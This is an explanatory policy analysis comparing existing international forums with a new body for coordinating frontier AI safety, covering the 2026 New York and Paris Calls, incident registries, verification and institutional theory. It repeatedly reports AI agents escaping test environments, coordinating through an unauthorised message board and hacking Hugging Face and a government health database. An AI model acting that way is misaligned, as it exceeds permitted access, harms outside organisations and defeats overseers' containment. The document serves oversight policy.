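# Existing forum or new body: how a coalition of states can organise international AI safety

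## The choice, and why governments face it now

International cooperation on AI safety is the joint work of governments to keep frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, under control. It includes testing the models, warning other governments of serious failures, and agreeing on what a company has to do before it releases one. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and people nearly everywhere use them. Governments have reached no worldwide agreement on how to handle the risks, and some would rather start without one than wait.

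Governments that go ahead in this way form a coalition, a subgroup of states that agrees to do more together than all states have agreed to do. A coalition can nest its work in a forum or set up a separate body. A forum is a standing organisation or regular meeting in which states already negotiate. Nesting means placing the work under the forum's legal authority or giving it to the forum's staff, which makes the forum the coalition's host organisation. A separate body has its own members, rules and mandate, and answers to no existing organisation.

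Suppose a dozen governments want to test frontier models jointly. They could ask the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to let its staff run the tests for those members that want them. Or they could sign an agreement among themselves, hire testers and open an office. Both routes require a founding instrument, the text that creates the body. This can be a treaty, a summit declaration, a host's decision or an agreement between agencies. Both usually require a secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares and carries out an institution's decisions. Inside a host, the coalition may also face a consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision by objecting. Either way, the coalition needs legitimacy, meaning that its own members, and the people and states its rules affect, accept its right to make rules.

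### The forums already in use

Governments have plenty of places to talk about AI. In roughly six weeks of mid-2026, as Brookings recounted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the G7 brought AI executives to its leaders' table, the UN convened all its members on AI governance, the UN's telecommunications agency held two large meetings, and China prepared to host its own AI conference. The main forums are these:

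- The OECD, with headquarters in Paris, is an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies that writes common standards in fields from tax to AI.
- The G7 is a yearly summit of France, the United States, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, with no permanent secretariat.
- The G20 is a similar summit that adds large emerging economies, including China, India and Brazil.
- The United Nations has 193 member states, and since 2026 it has had both a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all of them meet, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports to that meeting.
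- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications and sets technical standards.
- The International Network links the government institutes that test advanced models. Its full name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and until December 2025 it was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the global rules of trade.
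- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty whose members negotiate by consensus over particular kinds of arms, autonomous weapons among them.

China has also put forward a separate body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

### From a caucus to a treaty organisation

Few real institutions are purely nested or purely separate. The loosest arrangement is an informal caucus, in which some members of a forum meet before its sessions, agree on a common position and argue for it together. They need nobody's approval and very little staff or money. The Alliance of Small Island States has worked roughly this way in the UN climate negotiations since the 1990s.

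The host's governing council must approve an opt-in programme, and the host's secretariat runs it, but only the countries that join pay for it and steer it. One example is PISA, the OECD's comparison of what 15-year-olds can do in school subjects. A more ambitious one is the Inclusive Framework, in which more than 140 countries and territories, most of them outside the OECD, negotiate rules for taxing multinational companies. OECD staff do the preparatory work. Trade law has a counterpart for binding commitments, the plurilateral agreement, which binds only those members of a larger organisation that join it. The WTO's agreement on government procurement is one.

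A more independent option is to give the coalition its own agency inside the host organisation. The standard example is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which the OECD's Council created in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Not every OECD member joined. The IEA has its own governing board, budget and voting rules, but is legally part of the OECD.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, is a separate body, although its secretariat also works from OECD premises in Paris. The OECD provides offices and administrative support, but the FATF's own members adopt its standards, and the OECD's Council has no vote on them. A nested agency, by contrast, belongs to its host organisation.

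A coalition can also found a body by declaration. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20's leaders used a summit declaration to announce the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the world's financial system. No parliament had to ratify the declaration, and membership created no legal obligations. The most formal option is a treaty organisation. Governments negotiate a treaty, sign it and ratify it at home. The treaty gives the organisation its own legal standing and its members duties under international law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons, has worked on this basis since 1957.

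The choice of a body's founding instrument is separate from the choice of where to house it, so these forms do not fall on a single scale. The G7 created the FATF through a summit declaration in 1989, and the OECD then housed it. The IEA is based on both an OECD decision and a treaty among its members.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

Events in June put the question before government leaders. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, and the company took the models offline to comply, a reminder that Washington can cut off access. French President Emmanuel Macron, host of that month's G7 summit at Évian, thought it good that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models but called the measure a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). At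 the same summit Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked governments for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give states a venue for cooperation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told reporters that several proposals had come up and that he thought "the consensus was we need something".

The other was a run of safety failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and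 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive still at the company, put the chance above 10 per cent. Within days Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had called for AI development to slow down.

### The Call of 21 September

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a one-page joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories made three demands.

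The first goes to companies, which should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. The second goes to governments and regional organisations, which should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

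In their third demand, the leaders who signed ask the UN's members to build on existing international mechanisms and also to "explore creating an international institution". The new institution would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, an agreed level of dangerous ability at which states or companies must act. The leaders did not rank the two routes or name the existing mechanisms they had in mind.

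On the day they launched the Call, Stubb and Støre were a little more specific in conversation, and had at least three possible homes for the institution in mind. Støre compared it to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also personally preferred something like the IAEA, inside the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it belonged to the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays his remarks from Politico, presents this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre hoped that the G7 and the United Kingdom's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

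The president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, 22 people in all. Twelve of the countries are European, not counting Türkiye: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova and Kazakhstan, a small part of which is in Europe. The others are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Some press reports, including *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), give 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

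The countries that did not sign matter more than the number that did. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom or France. According to Stanciuc, Japan and India did not sign either. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the G20 presidency, so Britain's absence did not mean a lack of interest.

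The Call is not binding. It created no agency, thresholds or testing regime, and governments would still have to negotiate these, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting, after which experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

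### The Paris Call of 9 November

Seven weeks after New York, Macron convened about 50 people, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

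Far fewer governments signed than attended. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office listed six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already signed the September Call. Unlike in September, companies also signed. The ten were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations signed too: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign policy institute Ifri. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the US did not sign, although Bessent was present, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Further signatories can still join.

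The commitments, as summarised by ABC Color, fall under three headings. On evaluation, governments, developers and researchers agreed to establish a common framework for assessing frontier models and managing their risks. They will focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository.

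The signatories promised stronger early warning and reporting of serious incidents, and governments plan secure channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of reprisal. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

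These are political promises. The signatories did not agree on sanctions or compulsory deadlines, and they gave no international authority the power to order a halt, as Diario Huarpe observed in *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. They set no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. How much access evaluators will get is also unsettled. Researchers want to examine models in depth, but companies object that too much openness would expose vulnerabilities and sensitive data.

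The Paris signatories leaned towards using existing institutions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common evaluation framework "building on existing frameworks", and they intend to use the International Network's work for it. They cited as groundwork the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the Évian meeting, a UN Security Council session of 23 September and the September Call. They proposed no new organisation to set standards or verify compliance, but they agreed to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on sharing warnings and incident reports.

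## Deciding what the institution has to do

The institution proposed in New York would enable verification, among other things, while the mechanism that the Paris signatories agreed to study would only share warnings and incident reports. Collecting incident reports requires some analysts and secure communications, whereas verifying what goes on inside other countries' data centres requires inspectors and a legal right to enter. Whether the OECD or a new agency would do better depends on which of these functions a government wants.

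Gabriela Ramos, a former OECD chief of staff and G20 sherpa (an official who prepares a summit's decisions), argued in an October 2026 essay for IPS Journal that governments should first decide what the institution has to do. When crises broke out, she wrote, states concentrated on the problem and on what a new body had to do about it, rather than spending years on long communiqués or waiting for the perfect institutional fit. Her examples are the IEA, the FATF and the OECD's Inclusive Framework on tax. For AI, too, she would begin with the tasks and then supply the expertise and the budget.

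### Where the list of jobs comes from

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks an international institution could take on. Four concern the technology itself: safety research, expert consensus on risks and opportunities, the development of frontier models, and wider access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. The paper groups these tasks into four possible organisations: a scientific commission, a governance organisation for standards and perhaps monitoring, a partnership to spread access, and a joint safety research project. It leaves open whether these should be new or grow out of existing organisations.

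The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions* (2023), sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. One of them, stabilisation and emergency response, has no equivalent among the eight functions that Ho and colleagues list. Few people had proposed such a body in 2023, while plans for an "IAEA for AI" were common. Most of the proposals were vague about the features a body would need to work. The number of proposals doesn't show that experts prefer separate bodies, because the review deliberately concentrates on new institutions. To build political agreement, many authors wanted to put AI on the agenda of the G20 or a similar forum instead of creating a new body.

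The safety work now under discussion consists of seven jobs. Neither Call of 2026 asks governments to build frontier models together or distribute them.

### What each job demands

Scientific assessment requires the least from governments. Experts review the research and report what it shows, and each government decides how to respond. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ho and colleagues note that one of its assessments involved 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, already does something similar for AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report does not endorse any policy, which probably makes it easier for rival states to take part. Assessment needs wide membership,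 but little money and no legal force. Its weakness is access to evidence, since companies hold much of the relevant data. AI also lacks a research discipline as well established as climate science, so government nominees have more room to argue for their countries' interests.

Shared evaluation methods are a job for a smaller group. Two institutes can test the same model for hacking ability and get different results because one gave it better tools or more attempts. Agreeing on a method takes people who run such tests themselves, and few countries have many of them. They also need computing power and access to models before release, which a coalition cannot grant itself. The Trump administration lifted its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access only on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).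 Geopolitical rivalry may matter less here than elsewhere. *International AI Institutions* cites research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) argues for starting now, because existing institutes can exchange methods and agree on common reporting formats while the political negotiations drag on.

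A safety standard sets out what a developer has to do, for instance before it releases a model. An international body can write one without any power to impose it, and national law then makes it binding on companies. Standard-setting is slow and models change fast, so Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier states, or of like-minded states with the right expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks first. A standard may also conflict with existing laws. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, and the EU would presumably resist a standard that forced it to rewrite the act. Ramos's remedy is "functional equivalence", a principle from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention that lets countries use different legal means as long as the outcomes are comparable.

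Incident reporting became a concrete proposal on 13 October 2026, when more than 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among them. They were responding to the summer's escapes from test environments. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) quotes their three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, meaning technical limits on what a model can reach and do. At first they should "air-gap" such models, which means cutting them off from outside networks.
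- An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise safer ways of giving models outside access, and should record and track containment failures.
- Organisations must report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

The letter therefore combines standard-setting with a registry, and the registry is much easier to agree on. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, compared it to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries can report together without adopting a single system of regulation, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures and not as proof of an existential risk.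 His view is an objection to drastic limits on AI but hardly to a registry, since accident investigators collect engineering failures.

The registry does need legal force from somewhere, because the scientists cannot oblige a company to report. A month before the letter, six large American companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures, but it had no enforcement mechanism. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes one possible legal duty. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe to release. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. An international registry could then receive its reports from national agencies and would need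 no powers over companies. It would have to keep some reports secret at first, because a recent account of how a model escaped would also reveal a weakness that had not yet been fixed.

Verification means checking that states or companies do what they have promised. Ho and colleagues describe several methods. States can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An outside body can check whether states' regulations meet a standard, as the FATF does. Most intrusively, inspectors could detect and visit large data centres, roughly as the IAEA checks nuclear sites. More intrusive methods are harder to agree on, because states fear both that others will cheat undetected and that inspectors will steal their secrets. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors can check constraints on how companies develop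 and deploy frontier models. Even if they are right about the technique, governments still have to give the auditors access.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, somebody has to call the states together. This needs only a small staff, but the members must agree beforehand on what the threshold is, who judges whether a model has crossed it, and who may call the meeting. The home governments of the leading developers have to attend, since only they can readily order a company to stop, and much of the evidence will be secret. *International AI Institutions* cites as precedents the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring a health emergency and the 1986 convention that obliges states to give early notice of a nuclear accident. It also warns that a dangerous model may already be in use by the time states have met and agreed on countermeasures.

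Setting binding limits is the most demanding job. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, such as a ban on AI systems that can replicate themselves without human intervention. They suggested that states draft the limits, scientists publish verifiable standards, global forums endorse them and a treaty follow (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*). Less than a month before that deadline, governments have no such treaty. Such limits require every state that can build frontier models to take part, and they are worth little without verification, so they also involve all the difficulties of verification.

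Proposals seldom come with a budget, so the costs in the table are a rough ranking by staff and equipment.

| Job | Members | Secrecy | Expertise | Money | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | As many states as possible, rivals included | Low | Researchers from many fields | Low | None |
| Shared evaluation methods | The few states with capable testing institutes | Medium: open methods, closed test material | Very high, with access to models | Medium | None between states; access by contract or national law |
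| Safety standards | A small group can start; developers' home states must adopt them | Low | Engineers and regulators | Low to medium | National law makes them binding |
| Incident reporting | Developers' home states first, then others | High at first, lower after repairs | Security analysts | Low to medium | A national duty to report |
| Verification | Every state that has made the promise | Very high | Auditors, inspectors, data-centre specialists | High | Agreed rights of access, for inspections usually by treaty |
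| Convening states at a threshold | Developers' home states and those able to respond | High | A small team that can judge evidence fast | Low | Prior agreement on who may call a meeting, ideally a duty to notify |
| Binding limits | All states able to build frontier models | Very high, because of verification | Lawyers, plus the staff for verification | High | Treaty or matching national laws |

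These demands conflict because wider membership gives a scientific panel more authority but makes leaks more likely in a group that handles unpublished vulnerabilities. A coalition that wants both jobs done may have to assign them to separate institutions, or give a single institution an open part and a closed one.

### Does the job really come first?

Ramos would settle the institution's jobs first and its form second, which stops governments from arguing about the UN versus the OECD before they know what they need it to do. But form also decides which jobs members will accept, as an example in her own essay shows. She complains that September's Security Council session passed over AI's effects on work and inequality. The choice of forum had already excluded those topics, because the Council's mandate covers peace and security. Many members also warned the Council not to intrude on the work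 of other UN agencies.

The same holds for verification. *International AI Institutions* describes a milder arrangement, proposed by Trager and others, that a government might accept even if it would never admit foreign inspectors to its companies' data centres. Each state would regulate its own companies, and an international organisation would certify that the state's regulation met the common standard. Members would put up trade barriers against AI from uncertified countries. This would do much the same job as an inspection regime, but fewer industrial secrets would leave the country.

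Voting rules matter as well. Ramos wants the institution to have an independent technical body like the one that serves the Anti-Bribery Convention, whose country assessments need only consensus minus one, so a single objector, such as the country under assessment, cannot block them. If they needed full consensus, frank assessments would be rare. She also asks who would represent each state. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors meet, works because its members do roughly the same job at home. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries have no power to investigate or punish companies, so governments could agree on a task but have nobody suitable to send.

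So a government can start by listing the jobs it wants the institution to do, but that list is only a draft. The government then has to ask in what form the necessary members would tolerate each job, and redesign or drop any they would not accept.

### Why states try the cheapest option first

Ramos's advice resembles an established theory in political science. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), argue that states deliberately shape institutions to fit the problem they face. They compare institutions on five features: membership, the range of issues covered, how much work is done centrally, control (chiefly the voting rules), and flexibility. They attribute the differences to four properties of the problem: how much the parties disagree over who gets what, how tempting it is to cheat, how many actors matter, and how uncertain they are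 about one another and about the world.

The theory therefore predicts, among other things, that membership narrows as the temptation to cheat grows. A small club can watch its members more easily and keep the benefits for those who contribute their share. For shared test methods, where a state gains little by cheating, the theory gives no reason to keep others out. For binding limits it supports a small club, but such a club does little good unless it includes the United States and China, and neither signed the September Call.

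Governments do sometimes choose a forum this deliberately. According to Koremenos and colleagues, the countries that produce most patents took intellectual property to the WTO rather than the World Intellectual Property Organization, the obvious forum, because the WTO had better means of enforcement.

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), doubt that governments usually look so far ahead. (Duncan Snidal is an author of both works.) In their account, officials have limited knowledge and settle for the first option that is good enough. They go through the options in order of cost and risk:

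1. Use the institution that obviously deals with the subject. States refer an unknown virus to the World Health Organization.
2. Select one of several existing institutions. A North American trade dispute could go to the WTO or to the regional trade agreement.
3. Change an institution's basic rules, as the members of the EU have done in successive treaties.
4. Create a new institution. This is rare, and likeliest after a breakdown or a major crisis, such as the Second World War.

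A coalition on AI safety that behaved in this way would first pass its work to a body such as the International Network. If that body proved unsatisfactory, it would look for a better one among the OECD, the G7 and the ITU, then try to amend a mandate or a voting rule, and only then create a new body. States keep using institutions with known faults because a new one takes years to negotiate and may turn out worse. Merchants in Egypt were calling for a system to settle international trade disputes by the mid-nineteenth century, but the courts that provided it did not open until 1876.

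Koremenos and colleagues also expect states to ask early on whether an existing institution can stretch to cover a new issue, so the two theories are more similar than they seem. They differ on what a government does when the existing institution only roughly fits. Under rational design, it still compares the stretched forum with the best new body it could build, whereas a government that settles for good enough skips that comparison. The second description fits ordinary diplomacy better, although it was tested on commerce, where a mediocre forum mostly costs money. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, also finds rational design a weak and incomplete explanation for the growing number of informal bodies.

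Ramos's examples of quick action seem compatible with the view of Jupille and colleagues, who expect the founding of new institutions to be slow and difficult. The IEA followed an oil shock, the kind of crisis in which they expect states to create something new. Even then, the founders limited the work by housing both the IEA and the FATF at the OECD. In their book's *Conclusion*, Jupille and colleagues also report that states agreed fairly quickly when they could not foresee who would gain and who would lose, but fought over revisions later. Governments know very little about who will gain from AI rules, so they may find it easier to reach a first agreement than to amend it.

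A forum that issues a declaration every year can seem good enough until an AI incident occurs and nobody has the authority to demand a report. Governments can guard against this by setting minimum requirements for each task before they approach a forum. For incident reporting, these might be a legal duty to report in every member state, a deadline measured in hours, and a secretariat that can keep reports confidential.

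## Checking whether an existing forum can do the work

Once a government has set its minimum requirements for a job, it can check a possible host against them. Six questions cover most of the ways in which a forum can turn out to be unsuitable:

1. Does its mandate cover the job? If not, the coalition has to negotiate a new mandate before any work can start.
2. Who are its members? Each job has states it cannot do without. For incident reporting, these are the home states of the developers.
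3. Who can block a decision? It may be every member, a few states with a veto, or a host government that sets the agenda.
4. Does it have technical staff, meaning people who can test a model or judge an incident report?
5. Can it protect confidential information, both from outsiders and from members that should not see it?
6. Is its money secure, or could one unhappy member starve the programme?

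Weak staffing and thin budgets are the easiest faults in a forum to fix, because a coalition can lend it experts or pay for a programme itself. Confidentiality takes longer, because members need rules and have to trust one another to keep them. A coalition usually cannot bring in missing members or remove hostile vetoes. How much a fault matters depends on the job the forum would do. Poor confidentiality would ruin an incident registry but would hardly hurt a scientific panel.

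### The OECD

The OECD comes closest to having the right mandate. Its members adopted principles for AI in 2019, and its staff run the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process. Companies answer questions about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. Version 2.0 of the framework appeared in May 2026. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 31 organisations had reported by 1 December, and 26 of them build or deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents. Only eight said they assess the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, and those connections made the July incidents possible.

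The framework lets governments compare companies' practices. But companies take part voluntarily and describe their practices themselves, and OECD staff do not test the models to check those descriptions.

The OECD's work on incidents has a similar gap. Its Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which it contributed to the UN panel's first report, collects cases that the media have already covered, so it is good for statistics but of little use for early warning. To run the registry that the 400 scientists proposed in October, the OECD would need reports directly from developers or their governments. The United States may soon have such reports. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. It is unclear whether the US government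 would share these reports with the OECD.

Thirteen of the 20 countries behind the September Call belong to the OECD, as do the United States, Britain, France and Japan. China, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates do not, although the OECD can admit non-members to particular programmes and already works with several through the Global Partnership on AI. Decisions require the agreement of all members, but a member can abstain, which lets the others go ahead without binding it to the decision. The United States could therefore block a safety programme, or abstain if it disliked the programme but was not determined to stop it.

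Most of the OECD's staff are economists, statisticians and policy analysts. They could run a questionnaire or a registry without much retraining, but they would have to borrow people and computers from national institutes to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The OECD has more experience with confidential data than one would guess from its published AI work. It developed the encrypted system through which tax authorities exchange data about taxpayers, and an incident registry could copy that design.

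Members' dues pay for the OECD's core budget, and the United States pays the largest share. A coalition could partly protect its work from an American budget cut by setting it up as an opt-in programme that participants finance themselves, as they do with PISA.

### The G7 and the G20

Leaders at a summit need no mandate to take up a subject, but each year's host has a large say in what they discuss, which is a weakness. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, the French hosts brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders, and involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries. The leaders adopted nine declarations. The one Brookings describes in most detail is about children, and calls for age-appropriate AI systems and joint action against AI-generated abuse material. The leaders also discussed sharing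 incident reports, yet they did not mention the G7's Hiroshima process in their texts, although its new reporting framework had come out only a month earlier.

The United States will host the G7 in 2027 if the usual rotation holds. A coalition that wants more than a declaration from the G7 that year would need the Trump administration's help. The G7 also has no testers, no common budget and no place of its own to store confidential reports. Its members can launch a body, as they did with the FATF, but somebody else has to run it.

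The G20's membership is better suited to discussing binding limits, since the United States, China and India all belong. The G20 is also the clearest example of a host's influence over who attends and what is discussed. The United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, announced in late 2025 that it would not invite South Africa, a full member that later signed the September Call. The United States also chose deregulation, energy supply and new technology as the themes.

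Burnham, by contrast, will make frontier AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. The G20 decides by consensus, so British officials cannot get a declaration past Washington or Beijing. They can keep the subject on the agenda for a year and use the meetings to gather a caucus, but then another government sets the agenda.

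### The United Nations

In 2025 the General Assembly mandated two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. When the secretary-general nominated them in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions.

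The panel presented its first report in July. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. By the time the General Assembly opened in September, the panel had also published a brief on how a swarm of OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). So the UN already carries out scientific assessments and can produce one within about two months of an incident.

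The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the second body, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,000 people took part, and 170 countries sent representatives (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Brookings reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments prioritised building their own AI capacity, while most other groups ranked safety first. A coalition that ran its safety work there would therefore be working with governments that mostly have a higher priority than safety. The mandate is also short, as the Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

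The Security Council is the only one of these forums that can bind every UN member. On 23 September, with France in the chair, it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belongs to peace and security because AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, and either country can veto a resolution. The General Assembly plans to take up the subject again in a plenary on 15 December.

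Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, doubts that the UN can go much further. It argues that the UN cannot override sovereign states on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with it. Because members negotiate by consensus, they risk settling for what the least willing member will accept, a criticism others had already made of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. Spending cuts make the lack of capacity worse. *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that the United States has withdrawn from several UN agencies and sharply cut its funding to the UN. The UN has little leverage over a member that does not pay, because under its Charter a state loses its General Assembly vote only when it owes two full years of contributions.

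The Assembly prefers consensus but does not require it. In the vote on the panel, it outvoted the United States by 117 to 2. However, its resolutions do not bind states, and most frontier developers are in the United States. The panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A panel can review published research despite American opposition, but a testing programme that faced the same opposition would have few frontier models to test.

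Those who want the UN to lead reply that AI affects everyone, so a few governments and companies should not set the terms. President Lula of Brazil complained in September that technology companies were bypassing the UN and its panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office on 31 December, called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "credible and independent oversight". In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) points to aviation, where governments replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single UN agency and accident rates fell dramatically. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because ignoring AI rules does not yet carry a penalty comparable to the loss of flights abroad that countries risked by ignoring aviation rules.

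Finlay's practical suggestion is better. She would link the institutes of the International Network with the UN panel, so that the people who can test models work with a body that has a global view of what they should measure, and the UN would not have to hire any testers. Participants in a July discussion that Brookings summarised had similar ideas, and one compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's.

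Not all UN officials regard a coalition as a rival. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that governments need not wait for all 193 members before protecting children from AI. She added that countries acting together could shape the rules first, as coalitions from several regions had done on climate and human rights.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, is the only one of these forums with a treaty on AI. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States (under President Biden), Canada and Japan have signed. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

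Its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and two exceptions make it a poor fit for frontier safety. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing at the time, so they could fall under this second exception. A lawyer could argue that stealing data interferes with people's rights, but a coalition would not want to rely on that argument every time a model escapes.

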